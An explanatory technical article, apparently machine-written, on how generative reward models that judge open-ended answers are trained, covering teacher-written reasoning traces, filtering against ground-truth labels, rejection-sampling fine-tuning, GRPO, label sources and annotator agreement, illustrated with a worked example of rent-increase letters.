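# Training generative reward models to judge open-ended answers: teacher scores, ground-truth filtering and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

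## What a generative reward model does

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes out its reasoning, and then scores each answer or chooses between them. Developers use these models mostly in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a number (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that received high rewards. The model being trained is called the policy, and the language model that supplies the rewards is called the judge.

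### Why open-ended tasks need a judge

For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives mathematics and coding as the usual cases, since a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. OpenAI's documentation lists string comparisons, text-similarity scores and Python code as checkers of this kind that a customer can set up. These checkers can assess little of what makes a letter of condolence good. Two good letters may share hardly a phrase, so one could get a low similarity score when compared with the other. A script can confirm that the letter is under 300 words and includes the right name, but it can check little else.

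The same holds for advice, stories and reports. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) argues that no single yes-or-no rule can determine the quality of feedback on student essays, because good feedback has to be good in several respects. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about writing and roleplay in *EvoRS* and add that nobody can specify those respects completely.

Training only on examples of good writing requires no scores, but reinforcement learning needs one for every answer the policy produces. Those answers are new each time, and people cannot rate them all as they appear. The older solution was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a limited set of answers once and a reward model learns to predict their preferences, usually giving only a number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company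 DeepSeek, says that the company still uses rules and test cases to reward tasks that are easy to verify, but has replaced the number-only reward model with a generative one for the rest. Other developers have moved in a similar direction. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of GLM-5 define criteria such as expressiveness, creativity and coherence for chat and roleplay data, but warns that companies often document these practices only partially.

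A list of criteria like this is called a rubric, and a judge has to apply it to produce a reward. Li and colleagues point out that a judge can apply the same criteria by giving a graded score, checking requirements one at a time, or deducting points for flaws, and that these methods distribute rewards quite differently over the same answers.

### Three ways to produce a reward

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge named DeepSeek-GRM and classifies reward models by what they output.

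A scalar model outputs one number per answer and no text. To build one, according to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, developers generally take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a linear layer that returns a number. A common way to train it uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one, $y^+$, to the other, $y^-$, and minimises

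$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $R$ the model's number and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two numbers enters the formula. A score of 3.2 from such a model therefore has no meaning until another score stands beside it.

A semi-scalar model writes a critique and then outputs a numerical score from a separate part of the network. In CLoud (2024), one output layer, the language head, writes the critique, and another, the reward head, computes the score from the prompt, the answer and the critique.

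A generative model has no reward head. The score is part of the text, and a few lines of ordinary code pick it out.

Papers classify some reward models differently. For example, some models answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an answer is good, and the developer uses the probability of "yes" as the reward. Liu and colleagues classify these models as semi-scalar, while the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues classifies them, along with CLoud, as generative models with a scalar output.

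A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, but a generative model samples its text, so a second run can produce a different consideration and a different score, and the developer can pool the runs. Liu and colleagues built DeepSeek-GRM and a version of CLoud on the same base model. Pooling eight runs instead of using one raised DeepSeek-GRM's average on their benchmarks from 67.9 to 70.6. CLoud's average rose only from 68.5 to 68.8 because the scores from its reward head barely changed between runs, even though its critiques varied a good deal.

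Scalar models still have two advantages. They need much less compute because they don't generate text, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the compute generative judges need is an obstacle to using them at scale in reinforcement learning. Scalar models can also be more accurate on questions with verifiable answers. Given pairs of answers to such questions, the team's own scalar model picked the correct one 66.7% of the time, compared with 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM in a single run. The case for a generative judge is therefore stronger for open-ended writing than for questions with verifiable answers.

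### Reading scores from a text

DeepSeek-GRM reads a prompt $x$ and $n$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ together and writes one text, the critique $C$:

$$C \sim r_\theta(x, y_1,\dots,y_n), \qquad (S_1,\dots,S_n) = f_{\text{extract}}(C), \qquad S_i \in \{1,2,\dots,10\}.$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, and $\sim$ means that the text $C$ is a random sample from it. The function $f_{\text{extract}}$ finds the scores in $C$, and $S_i$ is the score of answer $i$, so each text yields $n$ whole numbers.

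The prompt template sets the format of the text. Liu and colleagues supply four general criteria (following the instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and instruct the model to write three things in order: further weighted criteria that suit the particular prompt, an analysis that compares the answers, and the scores, in a box that a program can find. They call the criteria "principles", and the main idea of their method is to have the same model write them before the analysis.

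In one case that Liu and colleagues print, a user had complained that a list of cryptocurrency prices was out of date. The first answer admitted that it had no live data and explained where to look prices up. The second apologised and supplied a new table of prices. DeepSeek-GRM wrote six criteria and gave the most weight (30%) to accurate real-time prices. It judged that the second answer did well on that criterion, but still scored the first answer 7 and the second 5. The dataset labels the second answer as better, so Liu and colleagues list the case as a failure and blame the model's inability to check live prices. Many readers would agree with the model, so the ground truth, the label that decides whether a judgment counts as correct, can itself be doubtful.

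To pool several runs, Liu and colleagues add up the scores. With $k$ runs, the total for answer $i$ is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j},$$

which lies between $k$ and $10k$ and so leaves more room for fine differences than a scale of ten steps. They shuffle the answers before each run, because judges tend to favour an answer for its place in the list (position bias). In another printed case, about a programming task, three runs gave totals of 20 and 27, and the label agreed that the second answer was better.

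A generative reward model's text may contain no readable score, a problem that scalar models do not have. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, gives an answer a 5 after three failed attempts to find a number between 1 and 10. That 5 then counts in the results as if the judge had found the answer mediocre.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

A strictly pointwise judge takes one answer and outputs one score. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which contains the user's query, a single answer, and an instruction to write a short explanation followed by a score from 1 to 10.

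A pairwise judge compares two answers and picks the better one. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the judge cannot declare a tie. It compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the pair counts as tied only if the two verdicts disagree. This method needs many calls, since comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28, or 56 with the swap.

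A listwise judge takes two or more answers to the same prompt together and outputs a ranking or a set of scores. The listwise judge in *RMGAP* ranks four shuffled answers, and the ranks become scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. These scores don't show how far apart the answers are in quality, so two excellent answers and two poor ones still get evenly spaced scores.

Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-GRM pointwise because it gives every answer its own score. They contrast this with "pairwise" judges, which select a single best answer, usually but not necessarily from two. Classified by its input, DeepSeek-GRM is a listwise judge whenever there are several answers, since one prompt contains them all and the template calls for a comparison. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues also lists it as pointwise, even though it defines pointwise judging as scoring each answer independently. The label could lead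 readers to assume that a 7 in one list equals a 7 in another, which nothing in the method guarantees. The DeepSeek-GRM team tested whether the input format affects which answer wins. Accuracy was 62.1% on helpfulness and 57.5% on harmlessness when the judge saw the best answer paired with each rival in turn, and 62.3% and 57.0% when it saw the whole list. The format therefore hardly affects the choice of winner, but these figures do not show whether the scores themselves stay the same.

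Showing the judge more than one answer can make its scores more useful, but apparently only when the answers are close enough in quality for either to win. *QUEST* (2026), which trained agents to write research reports, first had the judge score each report alone, marking every criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. About half of the scores were near the maximum. Its developers suspect that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare with, though the three-step scale probably contributed. They then compared each report with one by a stronger model, but the policy's reports lost nearly every time, and the scores fell too close to zero to be useful. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested judging formats by their effect on a policy trained on chat prompts without verifiable answers. On hard prompts, the policy improved as the judge made more comparisons, up to groups of three. On the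 other prompts, pairs were enough for most of the gain.

### Three training methods and one ambiguous abbreviation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. For each token, it raises the probability that the model assigns to that token given all the text before it. SFT treats every example as equally correct, including any errors it contains.

Rejection sampling filters the training examples before SFT. A model produces several texts for the same input, and those that fail a set rule are discarded. Running SFT on the remaining texts is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used it as the first stage of training DeepSeek-GRM, with a rule that compares the scores in each text with the ground truth.

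Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model in training produces a group of $G$ outputs for one input, each output receives a reward $r_i$, and the method computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

Training then makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and outputs with a negative $A_i$ less likely, in small steps and with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If four outputs receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1, $A_i$ is about +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the last. If all four receive the same reward, as when a judge gives every letter an 8, every numerator is zero and the group supplies no preference for one output over another. Because GRPO uses the group average, it doesn't need a critic, the second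 network that the older method PPO trains to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO can train a policy on a judge's scores, and it can also train the judge by rewarding agreement with the ground truth.

"RFT" refers to two different procedures. In DeepSeek's paper it means "rejective fine-tuning", which is SFT on accepted samples. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) expands it as "reinforced fine-tuning" but also uses it for training on selected data, and leaves reinforcement learning to future work. In OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* and an April 2026 announcement by Microsoft, RFT means reinforcement learning with a grader that scores the model's outputs.

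### The chain of steps

Training a judge starts with candidate lists, each with a label that records which answer is best or how good each one is. A teacher, usually a larger model, writes several judgments of each list. Each complete judgment, including its reasoning and scores, is called a trace. A consistency filter keeps only the traces whose scores agree with the labels, and the share of a list's traces that it keeps is that list's pass rate. SFT on these traces produces the judge. Testing the judge on lists it has not seen gives an estimate of how often, and on what kinds of prompt, its scores are right. If the estimate is good enough, the judge scores new answers from a policy, and GRPO or a similar method uses those scores to update the policy. Liu and colleagues followed these steps through testing, with a round of GRPO on the judge itself after SFT, and left using the judge in reinforcement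 learning of a policy to future work.

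## Assembling candidate lists and their labels

Suppose a prompt asks for a letter from a landlord telling a tenant that the rent will rise from $1,200 to $1,260 a month. Letter A gives the new rent and the starting date, explains the reason and invites the tenant to call. Letter B has the same facts but is curt. Letter C is warm but leaves out the starting date, and letter D threatens eviction if the tenant complains. Several people rate the letters from 1 to 10, and the averages are 8, 6, 5 and 2. The prompt, the letters and the ratings make up one labelled candidate list.

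Developers need many labelled candidate lists to train a judge. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-GRM on about 186,000 accepted traces, along with general instruction data. A judge can learn only the distinctions its lists contain, so what it learns depends heavily on where the answers and labels come from.

### Prompts and the models that answer them

Developers often take prompts from logs of real conversations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two public collections of chats with ChatGPT. The researchers sampled the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity, which keeps the most common requests from filling the dataset, and removed unsafe prompts. Seventeen models, ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, wrote the answers, with two different models answering each prompt. The open dataset contains 40,476 pairs of answers.

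Using several models does not guarantee different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Random pairs of answers to different prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2, though answers to the same prompt are naturally more alike. Nearly all the models described time as a river or a weaver when asked for a metaphor, and two Qwen models wrote the same self-help motto word for word. Four rent letters from four models could easily be four versions of letter A, and a label that ranks them would then reflect trivial differences.

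### Answers from the policy itself

A judge trained on other models' answers may have to score a policy that makes different mistakes. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues tested whether the training answers should come from the policy itself. They used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen3-32B as the starting model for the judge. The policy wrote 16 answers to each maths problem in a set that a simple program cannot mark, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled each answer correct or incorrect. Balancing the two labels left 18,774 examples. The judge read one answer at a time, wrote its reasoning and gave a 0 or a 1, and GRPO rewarded it when the number matched the label.

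The team also trained two judges in the same way on answers from other models. They then used each judge's rewards to train the policy, which they tested on five maths competitions.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Policy's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.20 |
| Qwen3-32B with no training as a judge | 41.88 |
| Trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B | 41.08 |
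| Trained on answers from Qwen3-8B | 40.41 |
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 43.41 |

Training a judge on other models' answers gave slightly worse results than not training it, even though both of those judges had improved on new answers from the models they trained on. The advantage of training on the policy's own answers is less reliable than the averages suggest, because most of it comes from two of the five competitions. On two others, the judge trained on those answers gave slightly worse results than both of the judges it was compared with.

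All of this concerns maths. For open-ended prompts, Whitehouse and colleagues used an untrained judge. They expect training on the policy's answers to help, but left it to future work. Their expectation is reasonable. If a policy often leaves out the starting date, its judge should be trained on letters like C, and threatening letters like D would help little. But *Artificial Hivemind* found that a single model tends to repeat itself, so a list from the policy alone may have little variety. The policy's early answers also become less typical as it trains. Adding a few answers from other models might be a sensible compromise, since it would also put some better letters in the list than the policy can yet write.

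### Pairs or longer lists

HelpSteer3-Preference contains only pairs. DeepSeek-GRM's training data mixes single answers, pairs and longer lists in one format.

A longer list provides more information per round of labelling. Four different ratings put the rent letters in order and so settle six pairwise comparisons. In general, $n$ different ratings settle $n(n-1)/2$. A label carries at most 1 bit of information if it names the better of two answers, 2 bits if it names the best of four, and $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits if it ranks all four. A longer list also makes lucky guesses rarer, since a judge choosing at random picks letter A half the time from a pair but only a quarter of the time from the full list. Liu and colleagues check only whether the best answer got the highest score, so they don't use the information that D is the worst letter.

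Longer lists give the judge more to read. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average conversation before the answer has 2,638 characters and the average answer has 1,695. A judge would therefore read about 6,000 characters for a pair, 9,400 for a list of four and 16,200 for a list of eight. Whitehouse and colleagues capped their judge's input and output at 4,096 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, a list of eight would leave almost no room in that input for instructions.

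Order is also harder to control in a long list. A developer can show a pair in both orders, but four answers have 24 orders and eight have 40,320, so developers shuffle the list at random and accept that some position bias will remain. Without shuffling, a dataset that usually put the best answer first would teach the judge to favour the first position. Human labels can also favour one position, but HelpSteer3-Preference shows little sign of this. Its average label is −0.003 on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second much better).

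Ties for first place cause more trouble, because Liu and colleagues require every list to have exactly one best answer. If people had given both A and B an 8, the list would be unusable until someone removed one of them. Coarse ratings make such ties common. If each answer were equally likely to get any whole number from 1 to 5, two answers would tie 20% of the time, but there would be a tie for first place in 36% of lists of four and 62% of lists of eight. Averaging several people's ratings breaks most ties, though a lead of 0.1 is hardly better than a tie. A dataset of pairs loses less data to ties, since it has to drop A against B but can keep A against D.

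The last choice is how far apart in quality the answers should be. Letters A and D differ by six points, and almost any model could tell which is better, so training on the pair adds little. Liu and colleagues discard lists that a model gets right on every attempt. Letters B and C differ by one point, and judges do badly on pairs this close. *Artificial Hivemind* collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers, and another 25 labels for each of 500 pairs. The scores of reward models and language-model judges followed the average human rating less closely when the answers were similar in quality. Part of that drop is statistical, because chance accounts for more of the variation in ratings when the true differences are small. But a judge will still have to compare close answers, because the answers it sees during reinforcement learning all come from one policy. A list with one wide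 gap and some narrow ones, like the rent letters, is probably better than a list with only wide or only narrow gaps.

### Where the labels come from

Human judgment is the most expensive source of labels. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people compared each pair and gave their reasons in 10 to 50 words. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and those who judged science or code needed a relevant degree or work experience. They could search the web but not use language models.

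The strength of a label depends partly on which company collected it. One company supplied the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and their labels cluster around "better" for one response or the other. A second company supplied the annotators for other languages, and their labels cluster around "equal". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to express stronger preferences, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from the older ShareGPT logs, may have been easier, so the models' responses differed less. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT but still drew strong preferences, which suggests that the difference comes from the companies.

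Written feedback costs even more to collect. For the companion paper *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to write two to ten sentences on each answer, starting with a verdict on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Annotators could read both answers before finalising their comments, which discouraged harsh verdicts for small faults. The cleaned data covers 81,642 answers. Feedback on letter C would probably mention the missing date, whereas a preference for letter A over letter C records only that A won.

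Checking answers against a reference takes far less work. Liu and colleagues used a rule to compare sampled answers to problems from MATH, a maths dataset, with the known solutions, and turned the results into pairs. Such labels are seldom wrong about the final answer, but they cover nothing else, and open-ended tasks such as writing a rent letter have no reference solution.

Another easy method is to damage a good answer. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark RM-Bench was built by having GPT-4o write good answers and then inserting errors, some of them a single word long, before people verified both versions. A developer could delete the starting date from letter A and know, without asking anyone, that the result is worse. But the damage can leave a clue unrelated to quality. *HelpSteer3* includes 3,274 cases in which annotators edited an answer badly, by ignoring the feedback,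 and someone later edited it well. The bad edits made the answer 122 characters shorter on average, and the good ones made it 33 characters longer. A judge trained on those pairs could do well by preferring the longer text.

The last source of labels is a stronger model. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used datasets. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 judges only 86.0% of the pairs in RewardBench, a test for reward models, correctly and that it favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Liu and colleagues relabelled part of UltraFeedback because of quality problems. By contrast, *TaP* (2025) reports that on 300 samples two people agreed nearly 80% of the time, a person and a model about as often or more (up to 90.33%), and two models more than 90% of the time. Models can agree because they share a bias, so their higher agreement does not necessarily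 mean that their labels are better than human ones.

High agreement can also come from a lopsided scale. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had four language models check whether legal answers were faithful to their sources. The models agreed 84.3% of the time, but they labelled 86% of the answers fully supported, so they would often have agreed by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa or a variant of it,

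$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If 86% of labels fall in one category, $p_e$ is about 0.75, and $\kappa$ comes out a little below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The disagreements mattered less than this suggests, because the preference pairs that the team built from the labels were largely the same whichever model did the labelling.

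People and models can also share the labelling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had people verify a small set of pairs and language models label many more, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. In each of eight rounds, they trained a reward model, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and sent similar new pairs for labelling. This stage produced about a million pairs, and automatic filtering then extended the set to 26 million. They used preferences rather than ratings because they saw no practical way to make people and models use the same scale.

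### How far people agree

A judge can learn from human labels only the preferences that people would repeat if asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember their users, ten people chose between pairs of answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one answer slightly better, only 17 of 29 choices matched (58.6%), and a sample that small can't distinguish this rate from chance. Of the other 46 choices, 34 matched (74%). The team tested its models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better.

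A simple model shows what this means for a judge. Suppose a person has a settled preference in every pair and reports it with probability $p$. Two independent reports then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

An agreement of 68% gives $p = 0.8$. A judge that always picked the settled preference would therefore match only 80% of the recorded choices, and scoring it against them would count the other 20% as mistakes. Collecting more labels helps, because the majority of three such labels is right about 90% of the time.

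Published figures can look much better than 68%. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, but calculates it after filtering the labels. The filtering kept the three labels that agreed most for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Suppose five people compare letters A and B and answer −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, where negative scores favour A. The first three are kept, their average rounds to −2, and the dataset records A as better. The final label doesn't show that two of the five preferred B, so the kappa describes the filtered dataset and is weak evidence of how often people agree on open-ended answers.

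Whether this filtering helps depends on why people disagree. Removing the two dissenters' judgments corrects an error if they misread the letters, but discards a real preference if they simply like short ones. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites research showing that disagreement on subjective tasks is often reproducible, and trains judges to predict how opinions divide instead of a single verdict. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. Adding annotators would not help, because it would only measure the majority's taste more precisely.

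Removing disputed pairs also leaves the judge without practice on them. *Artificial Hivemind* found that models followed human ratings less closely where the 25 annotators disagreed most, and suggests that the models had trained mainly on answers that people agreed about. If a judge must output one score, it might be sensible to keep disputed lists but use only their clear comparisons, since people who disagree about A and B can still agree that both are better than D.

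### Judging data from maths problems

Maths avoids these disputes, so it is an attractive source of training data even for a judge of open-ended answers. *LIBRA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, turns maths problems with reference answers into judging tasks. Models write many answers to each problem, and a checker marks each one correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. The judge then sees the problem and one of the models' answers, but not the reference answer or the label, and has to work out whether the model's answer is correct.

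The benchmark they built this way uses 204 difficult problems. Five models of very different strength each wrote at least 64 answers to every problem. The team used a rule to mark answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and used a model and human annotators to mark the rest. They removed the models' private reasoning and selected 3,740 answers, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones from each model. Without that balance, a judge could score well by recognising the strongest model's style and approving all its answers.

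For training, the team prepared more problems in the same way and had a teacher, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, judge the answers. The team kept only the judgments whose verdict matched the label, and applied the same filter to judgments of pairs from existing preference datasets. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on these judgments, mixed with ordinary question-answering data, and followed with a round of GRPO.

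Equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers may not produce equal numbers of accepted traces. On the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 recognised 91% of the correct answers but only 67% of the incorrect ones. If it did the same on the training problems, 1,000 answers of each kind would yield about 905 accepted approvals and 673 accepted rejections, so the judge would train on more approvals unless the team rebalanced the traces.

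Zhou and colleagues trained two judges, and comparing them gives some idea of how well training on reasoning problems carries over to other tasks. One judge was trained only on maths and similar reasoning problems, and the other was also trained on the preference pairs and general chat data. On PPE Correctness, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer, the reasoning-only judge scored 75.2% and the other 77.3%, while the best of the other models compared scored 68.4%. On PPE Preference, which uses choices made by people, the two judges scored 63.9% and 66.5%. GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge, scored 67.7% on that test, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 65.3%. The wider data helped most on RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, where it raised the score from 65.5% to 72.9%. Because the team added the preference pairs and chat data together, it is unclear which of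 them made the difference. The maths data seems to have improved the judge's ability to find errors but done little for its ability to predict what people prefer.

A reward model trained on labels that reflect more than correctness can also do poorly when only correctness counts. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on only their coding pairs, whose annotators had considered comments and style as well as correctness. It scored 54.8%, not far above chance, on the coding questions in JudgeBench, which test only correctness. Maths data might therefore help a judge notice that letter C has no starting date or that a letter gets the new rent wrong, but the judge needs labels from people who minded curtness to learn that letter B is too curt.

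## Getting reasoning and ratings from a teacher

A label records which answer people preferred, but SFT also requires an example of the reasoning that leads to that choice, written in the format the judge will use. Hardly any human preference datasets include this reasoning, so developers get it from a teacher model's traces.

### The instruction and the reply

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete instruction of this kind. The paper uses it to prompt the model being trained, without a teacher, but the instruction would suit a teacher equally well. It contains the conversation, the numbered answers and three steps.

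The model starts by naming the type of task, choosing criteria that fit the user's request and putting them in order of priority. The instruction includes sample orders. For creative writing, the order is understanding what the user wants, then creativity, then organisation. Safety moves to the top if there is any legal, ethical or safety risk. The model then assesses each answer on every criterion, and may compare the answers or quote from them. Finally, it must give each answer a different score from 0.0 to 10.0. Each part of the reply has its own tags.

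With a version of this instruction that uses whole numbers from 1 to 10, a teacher might write this trace about the rent letters, where responses 1 to 4 are letters A to D:

```
<rubrics>
Task: a practical letter. Priorities, highest first: the facts the
tenant needs (new rent, starting date), a considerate tone, clarity.
A threat or a legal risk outweighs all of these.
</rubrics>
<response_1_evaluation>
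States the new rent of $1,260 and the starting date, explains the
increase and invites the tenant to call. Nothing important is missing.
</response_1_evaluation>
<response_2_evaluation>
Has the same facts as response 1, so the tenant knows what to pay and
when. The curt tone could annoy a good tenant.
</response_2_evaluation>
<response_3_evaluation>
The warmest letter, but it leaves out the starting date. The tenant
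would have to write back and ask, so it ranks below response 2.
</response_3_evaluation>
<response_4_evaluation>
Threatens eviction if the tenant complains. This is hostile and
possibly unlawful.
</response_4_evaluation>
<score_1>8</score_1>
<score_2>7</score_2>
<score_3>5</score_3>
<score_4>2</score_4>
```

Compared with the human ratings, this teacher is a point more generous to letter B but puts the letters in the same order.

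### Do written criteria help?

A language model writes from left to right, so criteria can influence the scores, rather than just justify them, only if they come first in the trace. In the trace above, the order of priorities explains why letter C loses more points for a missing date than letter B does for being curt.

Liu and colleagues tested whether criteria improve judgments before they built DeepSeek-GRM. They had GPT-4o write criteria and then scores four times for each test item, and kept the criteria whose scores agreed with the ground truth. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B then judged the items with no criteria, with criteria they wrote themselves, and with the filtered criteria. The items came from Chat Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench, and from IFEval, the part of the PPE benchmark that tests how well models follow explicit instructions.

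| Model and criteria | Chat Hard (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, self-written | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, self-written | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written criteria barely help and that filtered ones help significantly. However, self-written criteria raised Gemma's score on Chat Hard by 4.9 points, although there was no similar gain on IFEval. The conclusion about filtered criteria needs more caution, because the filter used the correct answers to what appear to be the same test items. For example, if GPT-4o wrote "warmth matters most" in one attempt and "the date matters most" in another, and only the second attempt correctly ranked letter A above letter C, keeping the second criterion would give the next model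 a hint about which letter should win. For Gemma, the filtered criteria also came from a stronger model, so part of the gain from 64.0 to 68.0 may not be due to filtering.

The test therefore shows that good criteria can improve a judgment, but not how a model could find them without the label. When Liu and colleagues removed the criteria from DeepSeek-GRM's own traces, its average score across several benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5. This is better evidence for putting criteria in the traces, because the judge had no access to the labels.

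### Reasoning before the score

The same left-to-right argument applies to the assessments. If a teacher writes the score first, the explanation that follows can't change it, and a judge trained on such traces would learn to guess a score and then justify it.

Lee and colleagues provide indirect evidence that reasoning helps. In their system, LatentRM, one model writes a reasoning trace that includes scores. A second, scalar model reads the trace up to the start of each score and outputs its own number. LatentRM picked the better answer 82.8% of the time on RM-Bench, compared with 75.7% for an ordinary scalar model trained on the same data. The ordinary model also saw only one answer at a time, so some of the difference may come from comparing answers. Each result comes from a single training run.

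Their experiments also suggest that a written score loses some of the information in the reasoning. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well scores reproduced the correct order of a list, where 1 means every pair is in the right order and −1 means every pair is reversed. A generative judge trained to maximise $\tau$ averaged 0.588. A scalar model trained alongside such a judge to read its reasoning averaged 0.706. In LatentRM, the scalar model often recovered the right order even where the written scores gave the wrong one. A developer who keeps only the teacher's final numbers may therefore be discarding the more accurate part of the trace.

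### The rating scale

As with human ratings, a wider scale makes ties rarer. If four answers each had an equal chance of any whole number from 1 to 10, at least two would tie about half the time:

$$1-\frac{10\cdot 9\cdot 8\cdot 7}{10^4}\approx 0.50.$$

If scores were spread evenly over the 101 possible values from 0.0 to 10.0, four answers would include a tie about 6% of the time. Real scores are less evenly spread. A teacher that gives every competent answer a 7, 8 or 9 must give at least two of four competent answers the same score, however many lower scores are available.

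Lee and colleagues' ban on ties technically solves this, but it forces the teacher to pick a winner even when neither answer is better. If two letters were equally good, a difference of 0.2 in their scores would be noise, and SFT would train the judge to reproduce it. Lee and colleagues did not measure what the ban or the finer scale contributed. A reasonable alternative would be to use decimals, allow ties, and then drop the tied comparisons.

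A scale can also include a description of each score. For the rent letters, 5 might mean "polite, but a necessary fact is missing", and 8 "complete and considerate, with small faults". Such descriptions could make scores from different lists comparable. Lee and colleagues provide none and only instruct the model to keep its scores in line with real differences in quality.

Another way to fix the scale is to give the teacher a score it has already assigned. In *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a teacher corrected a poor answer and then scored the corrected version. In one condition, the teacher saw the poor answer's earlier score and its own notes on the correction. In the other, it scored both versions together without this information, and often gave them the same or nearly the same score. A small scalar model trained on the first set of scores reached 78.7% on RewardBench,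 compared with 75.8% for one trained on the second. Because the first condition provided both the earlier score and the notes, it is unclear which helped. A teacher may also overrate a correction it knows is its own.

### Temperature and the number of traces

At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most probable next token. Higher temperatures make its output more varied by giving less probable tokens more of a chance. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 at temperature 0 and 67.9 with one trace at 0.5. Pooling 32 traces at 0.5 raised the average to 71.0. These figures are for the trained judge, though a teacher probably faces a similar trade-off. Its trace at temperature 0 is likely to be better than a typical one sampled at a higher temperature, but a developer who wants several different traces needs the higher temperature.

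Sampling more traces helps mainly with hard lists. If a teacher judges a list correctly with probability $p$ each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct trace in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For an easy list with $p = 0.6$, at least one of three attempts succeeds 94% of the time, and at least one of eight succeeds more than 99% of the time. For a hard list with $p = 0.2$, the figures are 49% and 83%. The extra successes on hard lists are somewhat suspect, because a teacher that is usually wrong may have reached the right verdict by luck.

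Liu and colleagues sampled three traces per list from their teacher, DeepSeek-V2.5, and one more after telling it which answer was best. This hint makes a correct verdict more likely, but they found that the teacher sometimes took shortcuts in the hinted traces, especially on reasoning tasks, because it had less need to work out the winner.

### Several teachers and both orders

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at Alibaba to judge stories. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations but had not written down their reasons, so the team used Gemini-2.5-Pro to supply them.

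Its instruction, written in Chinese, gives the teacher the story's background, characters and outline along with the two continuations. The teacher works out what the scene has to achieve dramatically and writes criteria for that scene. It adds four general criteria (plot, characters, logic and pacing), analyses both continuations and scores each out of ten. For a comic reunion, the specific criteria might cover timing and awkwardness, which a general list would leave out.

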